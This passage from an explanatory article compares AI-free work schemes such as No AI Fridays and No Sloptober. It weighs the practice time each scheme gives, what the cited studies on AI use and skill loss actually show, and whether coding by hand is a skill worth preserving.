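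If a developer spends half of each eight-hour Friday coding by hand, fifty Fridays give 200 hours of practice a year. An AI-free October at the same daily rate gives 88 hours, followed by eleven months of ordinary AI use. By the rough calculation used earlier for pilots, a skill practiced only in October would fade by about 0.88 SD before the next October, compared with 0.02 SD between one Friday and the next. A developer who rotates five skills across Fridays, such as debugging and design, would return to each every five weeks and lose about 0.09 SD in between.

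The other half of Friday goes to email, meeting notes and similar work, and doing these without AI takes longer but may not preserve any skills. Coding by hand only on Friday mornings would give the same 200 hours of practice with half the lost output. But a whole day is probably easier to enforce, because nobody has to decide which tasks count.

The schemes differ more in what people practice and what happens afterwards.

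| | No AI Fridays | No Sloptober | Atlassian's AI-free day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Coding in general | Participant's choice | None in particular |
| Time without AI | About 50 days a year | 22 working days | One day; teams can repeat it monthly or quarterly |
| Who checks the work | Nobody named; AI code reviewers may comment | Nobody | Teammates compare experiences, not skills |
| The day after | Ordinary use until the next Friday | No rule | Team agrees on one to three habits to keep |

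### The studies that organizers cite

The organizer of No AI Fridays links to four studies as evidence that AI use builds up "cognitive debt", makes people less engaged with their work, harms critical thinking and hampers skill formation. All four concern the effects of using AI, not of taking a break from it.

Turner (2026), in *AI doesn't need to replace humans to weaken human capability*, reports that people in MIT's "cognitive debt" study who wrote with a language model showed lower brain engagement and performed worse once it was gone. A drop right after the tool is removed does not necessarily mean they lost a skill, and it does not show that one day a week without AI would prevent or reverse such a loss.

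Shen and Tamkin's skill-formation study supports the narrower rule of avoiding AI while learning something new. It did not test whether writing familiar code by hand on Fridays preserves a developer's existing skills. No Sloptober's suggestion to learn a new programming language therefore fits the evidence better than a general ban does.

No Sloptober's organizer proposes an experiment in which participants ask their managers to try less AI, or none, and measure the team's speed, incident rate and costs. These figures would show how the month affected the team's work, but not what anyone learned. Coding tests taken without AI before and after the month would measure that.

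### Competitors, deadlines and skills not worth keeping

An employee who holds back on AI may look worse than a colleague who over-relies on it. Steven Shaw, a marketing researcher at King's College London, told Dunham (2026), in *Is AI giving employees a distaste for effort?*, that this can lead to "a bit of an arms race". No AI Fridays avoids the problem within a team by asking the boss to have everyone stop at once, but rival firms still have their AI tools. A firm may be able to tolerate a 4% loss but could lose contracts over a 16% loss. No Sloptober's organizer acknowledges that individuals face this pressure and tells people to adapt the rules if their jobs depend on using AI.

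When deadlines allow, people can put work off until the break is over, as one student in the KAIST diary study did. A developer could spend Friday in meetings and give the hard tasks to her AI agents on Monday, getting almost no practice even though her output barely fell. Atlassian asks people to keep their usual responsibilities on the AI-free day, and allows exceptions where avoiding AI would block necessary work. No AI Fridays has a rule against peeking but doesn't forbid postponing work. A team could prevent this by deciding early in the week which task each person will do by hand on Friday.

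People also disagree about whether writing code by hand is a skill worth keeping. Some compare it to writing assembly language, the low-level instructions that programmers mostly stopped writing once compilers could produce them from simpler code. Carson Gross, whom htmx lists as its creator, rejects the comparison in *Yes, and* (Gross, 2026), arguing that programmers can predict fairly well what a compiler will produce, but not what an AI model will produce from a prompt. AI-generated code can also be needlessly complicated, so somebody has to be able to read it, and Gross tells students at Montana State University that they will not learn to read code unless they write it.

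This argument is strong for beginners, who risk never acquiring the skill, but weaker for experienced developers, who can already read code and might keep that ability by reviewing what AI writes. A trial could test whether people get worse at reading code when they stop writing it. No Sloptober's organizer leaves it to participants to find the gaps in their knowledge during the month and decide which ones they are willing to delegate.
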